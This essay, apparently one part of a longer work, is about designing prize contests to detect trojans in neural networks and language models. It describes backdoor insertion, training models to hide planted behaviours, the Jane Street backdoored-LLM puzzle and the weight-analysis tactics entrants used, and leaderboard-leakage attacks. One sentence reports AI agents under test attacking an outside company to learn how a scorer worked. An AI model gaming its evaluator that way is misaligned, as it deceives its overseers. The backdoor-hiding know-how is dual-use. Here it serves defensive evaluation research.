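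The four ways combined two methods of planting the behaviour with two methods of concealing it. In the first planting method, the researchers trained the model on 40,000 invented documents reporting that a fictional model called PRISM-4 has the behaviour, then told the trained model that it was PRISM-4. In the second, they used 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displays the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. To conceal the behaviour, they took answers in which a model confessed and rewrote them to remove the confession. The weaker concealment method trained the model on the rewritten answers. The stronger one also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.

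An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could guess the behaviour ten times per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. The average success rate was 51.3% on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment, and 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment. All 14 behaviours appear in both groups, so the difference must come from the training.

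The ranking of the tools changed as well. The best tool overall made the model continue many pieces of raw text outside the chat format. On models trained on documents, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs with the weaker concealment and 82.6% with the stronger. When models were trained on conversations and had the stronger concealment, no tool beat a chat-only agent by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 did worse than that agent.

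If a prize had used only the models trained on documents, this tool would have won easily. Sheshadri and colleagues note that its success on those models fits the format of the training data, since continuing raw text is a good way to recover what a model learned from raw text. The tool is clearly over-specialized. They warn that a benchmark with a single training configuration can create false confidence, and they don't know which of their configurations is closest to a future model that conceals something. Their main results also come from one base model, so those results may underestimate how much tools vary.

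Llama had some odd behaviors before any further training, and the researchers didn't remove them. An agent could therefore report a real problem that nobody had planted, and the answer key would count it as wrong.

### Faults that clean models learn unaided

Trojan detectors have the same difficulty with natural trojans, which are faults that a clean model learns on its own but that behave like planted ones. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a downloaded clean image classifier. Pasting a small square with a junco's eye and beak into the corner of hummingbird pictures made the model label 78% of them as juncos. The model had learned what a junco's head looks like, and a detector that searches for small patches that change the answer will flag it.

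More varied planted triggers can make these false alarms more common. In TrojAI's August 2020 image round, the planted patches covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a detector had to search for large patches to catch them all. But a large patch can also change the answers of many clean models. With the limit at 3,200 pixels, one leading detector could flag more than 400 of the 552 clean training models. Liu and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of the 552 had natural trojans that were hard to tell from planted ones.

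Their remedy is a second check on each trigger a detector finds. If the trigger turns class A into class B, they work out which internal features distinguish ordinary pictures of A from ordinary pictures of B, and compare them with the features the trigger changes. If the two sets largely overlap, they treat the trigger as natural. The check removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms, but it also made the detector miss up to 30% more trojaned models.

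False alarms lower a detector's score in a contest. Suppose 10 of a contest's 100 clean models have natural trojans. A detector that ranks every trojaned model below those 10 but above the other 90 has an ROC-AUC of 0.90. If 40 of the clean models had natural trojans, its ROC-AUC would be 0.60.

Reese and colleagues instead measured the problem by counting the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors got wrong. In nine of the first twelve rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean test models. In the August 2020 round they were 2 of 72, or about 3%, far below Liu and colleagues' 40%. The two figures are compatible because a natural trojan can cause one kind of detector to err while most teams' detectors still get the model right.

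The TrojAI evaluators checked whether natural trojans were distorting the results by searching the models from the September 2022 image round for small patches that worked like the planted triggers. Apart from rediscovered planted triggers, no patch worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. The evaluators concluded that natural trojans did not appear to be interfering with the metrics. This is limited reassurance, because most teams had been right about all but one of that round's 108 clean models. The conclusion also depends on the quality filter. If an organizer plants trojans that work 40% of the time, natural and planted triggers will overlap in strength, and false alarms will be harder to avoid.

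The organizer also has to decide whether flagging a natural trojan counts as a mistake. Liu and colleagues think it does, since the model's maker did nothing wrong and a careful user can still use the model. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) treats natural backdoors as being as dangerous as injected ones, because an attacker can exploit them without touching the model. For a prize that pays for detecting tampering, Liu and colleagues' rule makes more sense, and the organizer should publish it before the contest starts. Removing clean models with natural trojans would be a poor solution, because it would hide false alarms that users will later face.

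The clean models need variety too. In TrojAI's sentiment round of March 2021, half of the 36 clean models that detectors most often wrongly flagged were trained on the same set of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in the round. In several rounds, the clean models most often flagged had also received more training against inputs crafted to fool them. If all the clean models share one dataset and one training schedule, the contest will measure the false alarm rate for only that kind of model.

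### Dividing 100 planted models

The organizer of the invented $100,000 contest has 100 trojaned models to plant. Four insertion methods and five trigger types make 20 combinations, with five models in each. If a detector catches 80% of the trojans, the standard error of its measured detection rate over n models is √(0.8 × 0.2/n), which gives the following values:

| What the organizer measures | Planted models | Standard error |
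|---|---|---|
| One insertion method with one trigger type | 5 | 18 points |
| One trigger type across all four methods | 20 | 9 points |
| One insertion method across all five trigger types | 25 | 8 points |
| All the planted models | 100 | 4 points |

The results for single combinations are nearly useless, because a detector that catches only half of the trojans will still catch at least four out of five 19% of the time. It will catch at least 20 out of 25 only 0.2% of the time. Getting an 8-point standard error for every combination would take 500 planted models, plus 500 clean ones if the organizer keeps the two groups equal.

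Most organizers can't afford that, and they don't need to. Because every method appears with every trigger type, they can still compare methods using 25 models each and trigger types using 20 each. They can't cross all six factors this way, since even three versions of each would make 729 combinations. It's more practical to cross the two factors that matter most and choose the other settings at random for each model, whether clean or trojaned.

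Variety helps much less if entrants receive labelled examples of everything in the hidden set. They can then fit their detectors to all four methods, and the contest rewards over-specialization to four scripts instead of one. So the organizer should publish training models made by three of the methods and use the fourth only in the hidden set.

Suppose two detectors each catch 83 of the 100 hidden trojans:

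| Detector | Three known methods (75 models) | Withheld method (25 models) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69 (92%) | 14 (56%) | 83 |
| B | 63 (84%) | 20 (80%) | 83 |

The totals are equal, but B is the better candidate for use against an unknown attacker. A's fall of 36 points has a standard error of about 10, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that B beats A on the withheld method is weaker, because the difference is 24 points with a standard error of about 13 if their errors are independent. With 50 models from the withheld method and 50 from the known ones, that standard error would fall to 9. This seems worth some loss of precision on the known methods, where performance matters less.

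The organizer should withhold a whole insertion method, not just some combinations of method and trigger. If entrants have seen weight editing with word triggers and poisoned data with topic triggers, then weight editing with a topic trigger only tests whether their detectors work on a new combination of familiar parts. A new method also differs in details that nobody thought to list, such as where the target text goes. Having a different team write the withheld method helps, because one team will tend to reuse its own code and habits.

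An entrant could object that the withheld method may be unreasonably hard, or unlike anything a real attacker would do. The organizer can guard against the first problem by checking beforehand that at least one existing detector does better than guessing on it. It is harder to rule out that the method is unrealistic. The 8-point standard error covers only chance variation among the 25 models made with the withheld method, not the choice of method, which matters more if detection rates vary by 20 points from one method to another. Only adding more withheld methods can reduce the uncertainty from that choice, and an organizer who can't include several at once can introduce them in later rounds.

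## Deciding what entrants are told and what stays secret

A withheld method of inserting defects tests nothing if entrants find out about it before the contest closes. The organizer has four kinds of information and can decide separately whether to disclose each one.

| Information | What entrants gain if the organizer discloses it | What secrecy costs |
|---|---|---|
| The answers: which models have trojans, and the triggers | During the contest, the prize. Afterwards, a way to check their methods | Nothing until the contest closes. After that, much of what entrants could have learned |
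| The types of trigger and behaviour | A smaller search, and a way to recognize a trojan when they find one | Discouraged entrants and many false claims |
| The insertion method | The chance to build a detector for that method alone | Some realism, because real attackers may use published methods that a defender could study |
| The organizer's identity and habits | Hints about which triggers this organizer would think of | Trust, since few people will work for months for an anonymous funder |

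A real defender usually starts with very little of this information. The Anti-BAD Challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios* describes a 2026 SaTML contest on removing backdoors from language models. The organizers gave entrants no training data, no knowledge of the particular backdoor and no clean copy for comparison, to imitate the position of someone who has downloaded a third party's model. Two years earlier, Rando and colleagues gave entrants more help, such as a model that scored guesses. Jane Street's puzzle did not provide that kind of help.

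### Jane Street's three large models

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street released three backdoored language models and a smaller warm-up model, and asked the public to find what triggered each one. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* (2026), an entrant's account, quotes the announcement, which described each model's hidden trigger as "a specific way of prompting it that causes dramatically different behavior". Jane Street didn't describe the behaviour or name the models it had started from. The three large ones turned out to be versions of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion weights.

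Another entrant's account, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* (2026), summarizes the update that Jane Street published after the contest. About 15 people found the warm-up trigger, and three found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model. Nobody fully identified those of the other two large models. According to a third account, there were about 100 entrants.

The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model write out the golden ratio in English words. The first large model's trigger was a grid of "O" and "." characters, which stood for live and dead cells in Conway's Game of Life. In that game, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. Given only the grid, the model counted each cell's neighbours and printed the next state of the board. *Looking for backdoors*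 reports that the model went back to ordinary chat when "Solve this:" came before the grid or when X replaced O.

A result of zero out of about 100 on the second and third models doesn't help to rank anybody's method. Jane Street didn't disclose those two triggers, so outsiders can't tell whether the models were too hard or the planted behaviours didn't work as intended. The warm-up model's trigger was broader than Jane Street intended and often fired on any mention of pi. One entrant found so many prompts that produced the golden ratio that they doubted they had the real trigger and spent a lot of time looking for another.

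### When entrants don't know what a trojan looks like

Large language models do odd things without any tampering. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, Jane Street listed several false positives that entrants had reported. These included a model claiming to be Claude, a different company's model, when greeted as "claude", as well as German text and the effects of ordinary jailbreaks.

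Careful entrants also made mistakes. One entrant noticed that the first large model wrote a less secure login function when the system instruction was "Current year: 2025." The entrant reran the prompts, changing one detail at a time, and found that removing the colon or moving the line into the user's message restored the secure version. *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, the original submission, claimed a family of triggers based on these tests. But "Hello." had the same effect as the year 2025, and the year 2026 had no effect. The entrant withdrew the claim after the official answer came out.

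*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* (2026) describes how a two-person team went further. They exaggerated the changes that fine-tuning had made to each large model, saw it repeat certain words endlessly, and used a search algorithm to find inputs that produced the repetition. For the first model, the word was "ODE". As one control, they swapped words between models, and the search did worse. As another, they ran it on the original DeepSeek-V3, where it found no reliable triggers. Their answer for the first model was still wrong, because its official trigger is a Game of Life board.

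These controls showed only that the behaviour was specific to one fine-tuned model. It could have been a side effect of fine-tuning rather than something planted. The right comparison would have been a sham model fine-tuned the same way but without a trojan, which only the organizer could have made. The team wrote that the organizers had been deliberately vague and that it "lacked a principled way to tell them apart", referring to backdoors, quirks and side effects of the team's own method.

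In a contest on trigger recovery, the organizer can prevent most of this by publishing one sham model and a general description of the behaviour, for example "the model carries out a computation that nobody asked for". Another option is an automatic checker that answers yes or no to a limited number of guesses per day. This reveals little when the answer is a long phrase, but if the question is whether a model has a trojan at all, a single reply reveals the answer.

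### Secrets that entrants can read from the files

Jane Street didn't say which models it had started from, but entrants identified them from the configuration files and by comparing weights with those of public models. They then subtracted the public weights to find which parts Jane Street had changed. In the warm-up, these were the feedforward layers, which process each token separately. In the large models, they were parts of the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

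Entrants could also exaggerate the difference:

W(α) = W_public + α × (W_backdoored − W_public)

Setting α to 1 gives the backdoored model. Both *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* and *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* report that at about 5, the warm-up model wrote out the golden ratio without any trigger, and that by 10 it mostly produced gibberish. Entrants therefore learned what the trojan did before they knew what triggered it, and the two-person team could then search for inputs that produced the golden ratio. They found short strings containing "pi".

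Running this test on a large model means loading about 600 gigabytes of weights, which *Looking for backdoors* judged too expensive. On the last day of the contest, it instead broke the weight differences into their main directions and listed the tokens closest to each one. Tokens containing "O" and ".O" stood out in three early layers of the first model. After a few rounds with the list, Google's AI model Gemini suggested the Game of Life.

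An organizer who releases weights should assume that entrants will identify the starting model, and may as well name it. Keeping it secret slows beginners somewhat but barely affects experts. To test how detectors perform without a public model for comparison, the organizer needs to train a model from scratch or start from one they have never released.

### An entrant who investigated the organizers

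The third write-up, *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, was published on 23 March 2026 and claimed solutions to all three large models. Its author started with the user accounts that had uploaded the models and traced the people involved through public profiles, code archives and personal websites. One site mentioned an interest in Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until their input indicates a certain date.

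That suggested the trigger might be a date. The entrant's analysis of the first model's weights had also turned up assorted tokens, including "October". After trying many dates, they found that a system instruction giving the date as October 2025 made the model carry out a repetitive request that it otherwise refused. Other months in 2025 and October of other years did not have this effect. Another entrant congratulated them on completely solving the challenge.

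On 12 May, after Jane Street had announced the winners, the entrant posted a retraction. All three answers were wrong, and so was the answer to the warm-up. Jane Street named weight analysis, which the entrant had used, as one of three approaches that had worked. The entrant's analysis had produced many "." and "O" tokens, the characters that made up the real trigger, but the entrant had discarded them as noise and kept tidier English words like "October".

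The background research probably did harm in this case by making a date seem a more plausible guess. With a different organizer, it might have led to a winning guess. People who invent triggers by hand tend to draw on what they like, and an entrant who guesses a trigger from somebody's hobbies has learned nothing about finding trojans. Having strangers compile files on them is also unpleasant for the staff.

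The simplest protection is to draw triggers at random from a large list, so that they don't reflect anyone's interests. The organizer can also upload the models from a fresh account and forbid entrants from researching individuals. Hiding the organization itself makes little sense, because entrants want to know who will pay them. But it is worth concealing who wrote the withheld insertion method, particularly if that person has published code.

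### Disclosing some answers and keeping others

An organizer can also reveal part of the answer key. A 2024 SaTML contest tested interpretability tools on an image classifier with 16 trojans. Its organizers told entrants about 12 of the trojans and kept the triggers of the other four secret for entrants to work out themselves. For the 12 disclosed trojans, entrants made pictures from the model's internals, and the organizers tested whether people who saw the pictures could pick the trigger from a list.

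Disclosing the 12 let entrants develop their tools against known answers, and the organizers reported that entries set a new record on them, although helping people recognize triggers reliably remained hard. Comparing results on the two groups can't isolate the effect of secrecy, because the groups also differed in other ways. Entrants had to name the four secret triggers unaided, which is harder than picking a trigger from a list. The secret triggers were also all everyday objects, which worked far less often than the patches among the 12. Any of these differences could explain why an entrant did worse on the secret four. A cleaner design would plant several trojans of each type, choose at random which ones to disclose, and set the same task for both groups.

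The case for keeping answers secret is much weaker once the contest is over. Jane Street's *can you reverse engineer our neural network* fully explains the solution to another of its puzzles, so people who failed can see what they missed. People who worked on the second and third backdoored models have no such explanation. One reason to wait is that publishing a trigger ends the puzzle, and *Looking for backdoors* expresses the hope that Jane Street will keep the answers to itself and reopen access. A fixed disclosure date would suit both the people who want the answers and those who want to keep trying.

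### Proving that the answer was fixed in advance

If the organizer reveals the answers only after seeing the entries, losing entrants have to trust that nobody changed the answers. A cryptographic commitment removes that need. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter of the text changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

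1. The organizer writes down the answer in a fixed format, for example "model 37, trojaned, trigger: seven green lanterns", along with a fingerprint of the model file.
2. They generate a random 256-bit number and attach it to the answer.
3. They run the combined text through a hash function such as SHA-256 and publish the result before the contest opens.
4. After the contest closes, they publish the answer and the random number.
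5. Anyone can repeat step 3 and check that the result matches.

The random number stops entrants from guessing the answers. If the organizer publishes a hash of only the word "clean" or "trojaned" for each of 200 models, an entrant can hash both words and work out every answer. Each model also needs its own random number. If they all share one, revealing it to prove one model's answer exposes the other 199. With separate numbers, an organizer can disclose one answer now, hold two back as Jane Street did, and later prove that those two never changed.

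Vulcora, a security-research company, used this scheme in its July 2026 contest, *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*. It offered a bounty to anyone who recovered one trigger, and the amount doubled daily until 20 July, up to $51,200. Vulcora released seven models built from the same small public model. One was a teaching example with a published trigger, five were decoys, and one had a secret trigger. Vulcora's commitment covered which model had the secret trigger, the trigger itself, the output it produced and the fingerprints of all seven model files. For the teaching example, Vulcora supplied a few lines of code that recompute the published hash, so entrants could practise the check.

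The commitment shows that Vulcora chose the answer in advance, but not that anybody could have found it. The trigger in the teaching example is a 13-word sentence. If the secret one is equally long and uses only the 1,000 most common words, there are 10³⁹ possible sentences. A near miss has no effect, so an entrant who improves a guess step by step can't tell whether they're getting closer. Vulcora itself said that it couldn't recover such a trigger, and a company in that position risks little by offering a large bounty.

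Vulcora's claims about existing tools need separate evidence. It said that every backdoor scanner it could run on these models missed the backdoor, and that a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious. Guessing would often produce this result, because a scanner that scores the six unsolved models at random will rank at least one of the five decoys above the backdoored one five times out of six. The result therefore doesn't show that such scanners are worse than useless, as a commenter on Vulcora's *Backdoor Challenge Announcement* concluded. The commenter sensibly asked Vulcora to publish each scanner's score on all seven models as well as the answer. The backdoor may also be fragile in practice, since Vulcora warned that the teaching example works only at full 32-bit precision, and people often run models at lower precision.

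Around 21 July, Vulcora's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, listed an article announcing that Vulcora had revealed the answer. According to the article's title, the backdoored model had been the least suspicious of the seven. The page doesn't mention a winner.

### Should the insertion method be public?

Cryptographers have long followed Kerckhoffs's principle, that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Someone who applies the same thinking to trojan contests will object to a secret insertion method, because a good detector should work even when everyone knows how the trojans were inserted. A secret method also rewards entrants who happen to guess it, and outside researchers can't examine hidden models for shortcuts or repeat the experiment.

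The usual reply is that secrecy and publication test different things. Secrecy tests transfer, meaning how well a detector works on something its author never saw. If entrants knew the insertion method, a high score might only reflect over-specialization to it. Publication tests robustness, because it lets attackers and defenders study each other's methods and respond.

The reply is right, but it leaves out who is doing the studying. Publishing the insertion method helps the detector's author. Kerckhoffs was worried about what the enemy knows, and in this setting the enemy is an attacker who has read the detector's code. Putting the two kinds of knowledge together gives four possible contests:

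| | The attacker hasn't seen the detector | The attacker has seen the detector |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's author knows the insertion method | The organizer publishes the method at launch | The two sides take turns, with everything public |
| The detector's author doesn't know the insertion method | The organizer keeps the method secret until the end | The organizer designs a new method after reading the entries |

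The bottom-right case is the hardest for a detector and probably the closest to real use, at least once the detector becomes popular. Neither a fully open contest nor an ordinary secret one covers it. The organizer could pay a second team to read the leading entries after the deadline and try to plant trojans that evade them. This should count as a separate result, because a detector that fails against someone who has studied it may still catch attackers who haven't.

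An open test can also follow a blind one. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found the objective. The researchers then studied eight auditing techniques, with the objective known, to see where each one helped. Four teams and one model are too few to establish a success rate, but the order is worth copying because a blind test is no longer possible once people know the answer.

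### A release schedule

For the invented $100,000 contest, in which the organizer withholds one of four insertion methods, the schedule could look like this:

| When | What the organizer publishes | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | The rules, the starting models, labelled models and code for the three known methods, one fully explained example, fingerprints of the hidden models, and a commitment for each | The labels and triggers of the hidden models, the fourth method and who wrote it |
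| Halfway, on a date set in the rules | A list of common false positives | The same as at launch |
| After the deadline, once the organizer has run every entry | The answers and random numbers for all models the organizer won't use again, and every entrant's score on each of them | Any models held back for a later round |
| Within three months | The code for the fourth method | The same held-back models |
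| At most a year after the deadline | The remaining answers and random numbers | Nothing |

Everyone should receive the halfway information at the same time, including people who haven't asked for help. If the contest asks for triggers, the organizer can also release a hint on that date about any model that nobody has solved. The organizer should promise this in the rules at launch, so that nobody suspects them of inventing a hint to favour one team.

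The organizer should protect held-back models from leaks so that they can be used to check whether an entry keeps working. The models and their answers should be published on the final date even if nobody has solved them. Only the fourth method's code might justify a delay, since it could help attackers if the method hides trojans unusually well. In that case the organizer can still publish the models and answers on time and give the code only to researchers who ask for it.

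## Testing entries on hidden models and in later rounds

Every entrant's detector has to examine the hidden models, so the organizer can't just lock them away until the deadline. A detector could copy information out while it runs, though a well-isolated server can largely prevent this. Each score the organizer sends back also reveals a little about the answers, and this continues for as long as the contest has a leaderboard.

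### TrojAI's test server

In a sequestered evaluation, entrants submit a program, and the organizer runs it on hidden cases that the entrants never see. Reese and colleagues describe how NIST did this for TrojAI:

1. A team registered and named a contact at its institution, whom NIST could call if a program did something suspicious. The team then packed its detector and all the software it needed into a single file, called a container, and shared the file through Google Drive.
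2. NIST's system looked for new files about every ten minutes. It had to fetch them itself because security policy allowed no incoming connections.
3. The team could first try the container on a small debugging server, which used a few of the public training models and a short time limit. This showed whether the program worked on NIST's machines without exposing any hidden models.
4. For an official attempt, the system copied the container to a virtual machine, which works like a separate computer, and cut off its internet access. The detector then examined the hidden test models.
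5. When the detector finished, the system copied the results out, computed the scores and updated the public leaderboard. Only the team received the logs.
6. The team waited out the 12-hour limit before it could submit again.
7. NIST ran the best detectors on the holdout set. Later, when it kept old rounds open, it did this whenever the evaluators saw a need.

NIST could have sent the test models to the teams instead. Reese and colleagues reject this because people could then study the models by hand, and the programme's goal was automatic tools. A prize organizer has another reason not to send them, since an entrant who had the hidden models could try thousands of approaches on them.

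A detector needs the hidden models but not their labels, so the organizer can compute the scores afterwards on another machine. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that AI agents under test had attacked an outside company, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. This is a good reason to keep answer keys where entries can't reach them.

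Logs can leak information about the hidden models, since an entrant could write a detector that prints a description of each one. It's safer to return full logs only from the debugging server, where the models are public, and to return only a score or an error code from official attempts.

### What the server costs entrants and the organizer

Researchers often write code assuming they will be there to restart it when it fails, but a container has to run unattended. If a bug appears only on the organizer's machines, the team has to rebuild the container, upload it, and wait for the system to detect it and return a result. This favours teams that include a good software engineer.

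TrojAI's official submissions also needed a standard interface that let NIST retrain the detector on a new batch of similar models. This was more work for the teams, but it let NIST use a detector after its round had ended.

NIST's server started with six V100 graphics processors and a terabyte of memory, divided into four virtual machines for official attempts and two for debugging. The computing time needed for testing depends on how slow the detectors are. Suppose each detector in the invented $100,000 contest takes five minutes per model. One pass over 200 hidden models would take about 17 processor-hours, so 40 entrants with ten submissions each would use about 6,700 processor-hours, while training the 200 models takes only 1,000 to 2,000.

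Testing entries on large language models can take much longer. In TrojAI's October 2024 round on removing trojans from them, the teams' best entries took 4.5 to 19 hours on just 21 test models. The organizer therefore needs a time limit. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest that gave each program 90 hours on one V100 GPU to judge 10,000 short videos, though most finished in ten hours.

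### How scores give away the answers

The 100 coin-tossing detectors described earlier reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.79 in this way. The size of the effect is easier to derive for accuracy, the share of models that a submission labels correctly. Suppose there are n hidden models, half of them trojaned, and k submissions that guess at random. The organizer reports each submission's exact accuracy.

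1. A random submission's accuracy averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). For 200 models, this is 3.5 points.
2. The entrant reverses every answer in any submission that scored below 50%. All the submissions now score 50% or more, and they exceed it by 0.4/√n on average, because a normal variable lies about 0.8 standard deviations from its mean on average. For 200 models, the excess is 2.8 points.
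3. For each model, the entrant takes a majority vote of the k submissions. The number of correct votes averages k(0.5 + 0.4/√n), with a standard deviation of about √k/2.
4. The vote is right if more than k/2 submissions are right. The average number of correct votes exceeds k/2 by 0.4k/√n, which is 0.8√(k/n) standard deviations.

The vote's apparent accuracy is therefore about

Φ(0.8√(k/n))

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. With 50 submissions and 200 models, this gives Φ(0.4), or about 66%. On new models, the vote is still right only half the time.

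| Random submissions | Apparent accuracy on 200 models | Apparent accuracy on 2,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66% | 55% |
| 200 | 79% | 60% |
| 450 | 88% | 65% |

The last row matches the number of scores an entrant could see in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge. An entrant with a real detector could use the vote only for models on which the detector gives unclear results, and this would be hard to notice.

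In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) analyse a similar attack that discards submissions scoring below 50% instead of reversing them. It needs about twice as many submissions for the same effect. They prove that with k submissions and n hidden models, the inflation grows at least in proportion to √(k/n), even when the organizer rounds scores to steps of 1/√n, or about 7 points for 200 models. Rounding to the nearest 5 points, for instance, would make about half of the random submissions show exactly 50%. But the entrant could ignore those, and a vote of the rest would do about as well as before.

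### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a new leaderboard score only when a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again, so the team learns only that the submission wasn't clearly better.

"The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" recommends that real contests update the displayed score only when a new submission beats the previous best by at least one standard error of the difference between them. For random guesses on 200 models, that margin is about 5 points. An entrant who makes 50 random submissions would usually see the displayed score improve once or twice and stay below 60%.

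The Ladder comes with a guarantee that covers any strategy for choosing submissions. With high probability, the displayed score differs from the true score of the team's best submission so far by at most a constant times

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

The number of submissions, k, appears in this bound only inside a logarithm. Going from 50 submissions to 5,000 multiplies √k by ten, but with n = 200 models it multiplies the bound by only about 1.15. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than about √(log(k)/n).

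The guarantee is too loose to help a small contest. With 200 models and 50 submissions, the detailed formula allows an error of more than 50 points. Guaranteeing an error of at most 5 points would take about 250,000 models.

The rule performs much better in practice than the guarantee suggests. Blum and Hardt simulated an attack on a leaderboard of 4,000 cases. The ordinary leaderboard's scores became badly inflated, while the Ladder's error stayed within what luck alone would produce. They also used the Ladder to recompute the results of a real contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions, which had 1,785 valid submissions and a leaderboard of 3,600 cases. The rankings hardly changed, so the Ladder seems to do honest entrants little harm when the leaderboard is large. With 200 models, the margin could easily keep a real improvement of two or three points from showing in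 the score.

An entrant can get around the rule by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running a separate Ladder for each rank instead of each team, so that extra accounts don't help an entrant. Asking every team for an institutional contact, as NIST did, makes extra accounts harder to open.

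### Whether TrojAI's scores leaked

The TrojAI evaluators found no sign of leakage in the February 2021 image round. They ran the submitted detectors on the round's 1,007 training models, 288 test models and 288 holdout models, and plotted three teams' results over time. Detectors often did better on the training models than on the hidden test and holdout models, but their test results were not clearly better than their holdout results.

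One of the three teams made many submissions but never came close to the round's target, so it evidently wasn't learning the answers from its scores.

The check would have missed a small leak. For a detector with a true accuracy of 90%, the difference between its scores on two sets of 288 models has a standard error of 2.5 points, so chance could easily hide an inflation of 3 or 4 points. The language-model rounds had no holdout set, even though the April 2024 round had only 12 test models. On 12 models, combining 12 random submissions by vote would give an apparent accuracy of about 79%.

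Blum and Hardt offer a plausible reason why leaderboards often leak less than they could. An entrant who checks only whether the latest submission clearly beats the previous best is in effect following the Ladder rule voluntarily. TrojAI's teams may well have done this, but entrants competing for money may not.

### The Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2020

A holdout set made by the same procedure can't reveal over-specialization, and the Deepfake Detection Challenge shows how much that can matter. Facebook and its partners ran this $1 million contest from December 2019 to March 2020. Entrants wrote programs that estimated the probability that a video contained a swapped face. Facebook gave them about 119,000 public clips for training, most of them fakes it had made from footage of paid actors.

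The public leaderboard used 4,000 hidden clips, all made by the organizers. The organizers chose the winners using 10,000 other clips. Half came from the internet, and the rest were the organizers' own and featured actors who hadn't appeared before. The organizers added new distractions, such as a dog mask. They also put the logo of a deepfake YouTube channel on genuine videos only, to catch programs that had learned to associate the logo with fakes. The rules forbade training on YouTube data.

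The final rankings differed a good deal from the public leaderboard. Meta AI (2020) reported that the winner had been fourth on the leaderboard, and that the next four finishers had been 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th.

This table gives the winners' log loss, the same measure as TrojAI's cross-entropy. Lower is better, and a program that answers 50% for every clip gets 0.69.

| Final place | Organizers' clips | Internet clips | All private clips |
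|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Selim Seferbekov | 0.198 | 0.661 | 0.428 |
| 2. WM | 0.179 | 0.681 | 0.428 |
| 3. NTechLab | 0.170 | 0.704 | 0.435 |
| 4. Eighteen Years Old | 0.188 | 0.683 | 0.435 |
| 5. The Medics | 0.216 | 0.662 | 0.437 |

More than three quarters of the winner's loss came from the internet clips. NTechLab would have finished ahead of the other four if the private set had contained only the organizers' clips, but it had the worst result of the five on the internet clips, where it did slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

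Selection explains part of this reversal. Among five entries with nearly equal totals, an entry that does better on one half must do worse on the other. Across all the submissions, Dolhansky and colleagues found that programs that did well on the organizers' clips also tended to do well on the internet clips. The best programs reached a ROC-AUC of 0.734 on the internet clips, so they could rank those clips fairly well even though their probabilities were poor.

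Score leakage can't explain most of the fall. According to Meta AI, entrants submitted 35,109 models, or about 17 per participant. By the voting formula, 17 random submissions on 4,000 clips would inflate accuracy by only about two points. The internet clips may also have been harder, but the programs had been trained on one organizer's fakes and were tested on other people's.

Press reports gave a different pair of accuracy figures, 82.56% on the public data and 65.18% on the private data. *Neowin's Facebook announces the results of its Deepfake Detection Challenge* attributes both to the winner. *VentureBeat's Facebook detection challenge winners spot deepfakes with 82% accuracy* attributes the first to the best model on the public data, where the winner placed fourth. The two figures probably belong to different models, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much any one model's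 accuracy dropped.

A recent deepfake contest limited leakage more strictly. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a public test set that the organizers released only 24 hours before the test phase ended, with one submission per team. The organizers then ran the leading programs on an unknown private set, and those results took precedence in the final ranking. Because the ranking changed little, they concluded that nobody had tuned a program to the public test set. This doesn't establish that the programs would work on other people's fakes.

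### Three later tests and the failures they detect

After the leaderboard closes, the organizer can test the entries again in three ways.

| Later test | Failure it can detect | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh cases from the same process | Overfitting to the training models or the leaderboard | Over-specialization to that process |
| Cases from a withheld insertion method | Over-specialization to the known methods | Weakness against still other methods |
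| Cases created after entries close | Advance knowledge of the hidden cases, through leaks or published data | Over-specialization, if the organizer reuses the known process |

An entrant who bribes a member of staff for the answer key will pass the withheld-method test if the key also covers the models used in that test. The organizer can guard against this by making new models for a later round, since nobody can leak models that don't exist yet. But if the organizer makes them with the published code, a detector that works only on defects planted by that code will do well on them.

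The K Prize, a contest for AI programs that fix software, tested entries on problems created after the deadline. Konwinski (2024), in *Konwinski Prize*, offered $1 million for an open-source AI that could solve more than 90% of a new version of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problem reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. Konwinski used new problems because the original test set is public and an AI may have seen the solutions during training. The first round closed in March 2025 with 616 teams (Konwinski, *K Prize round one closed; what's next*).

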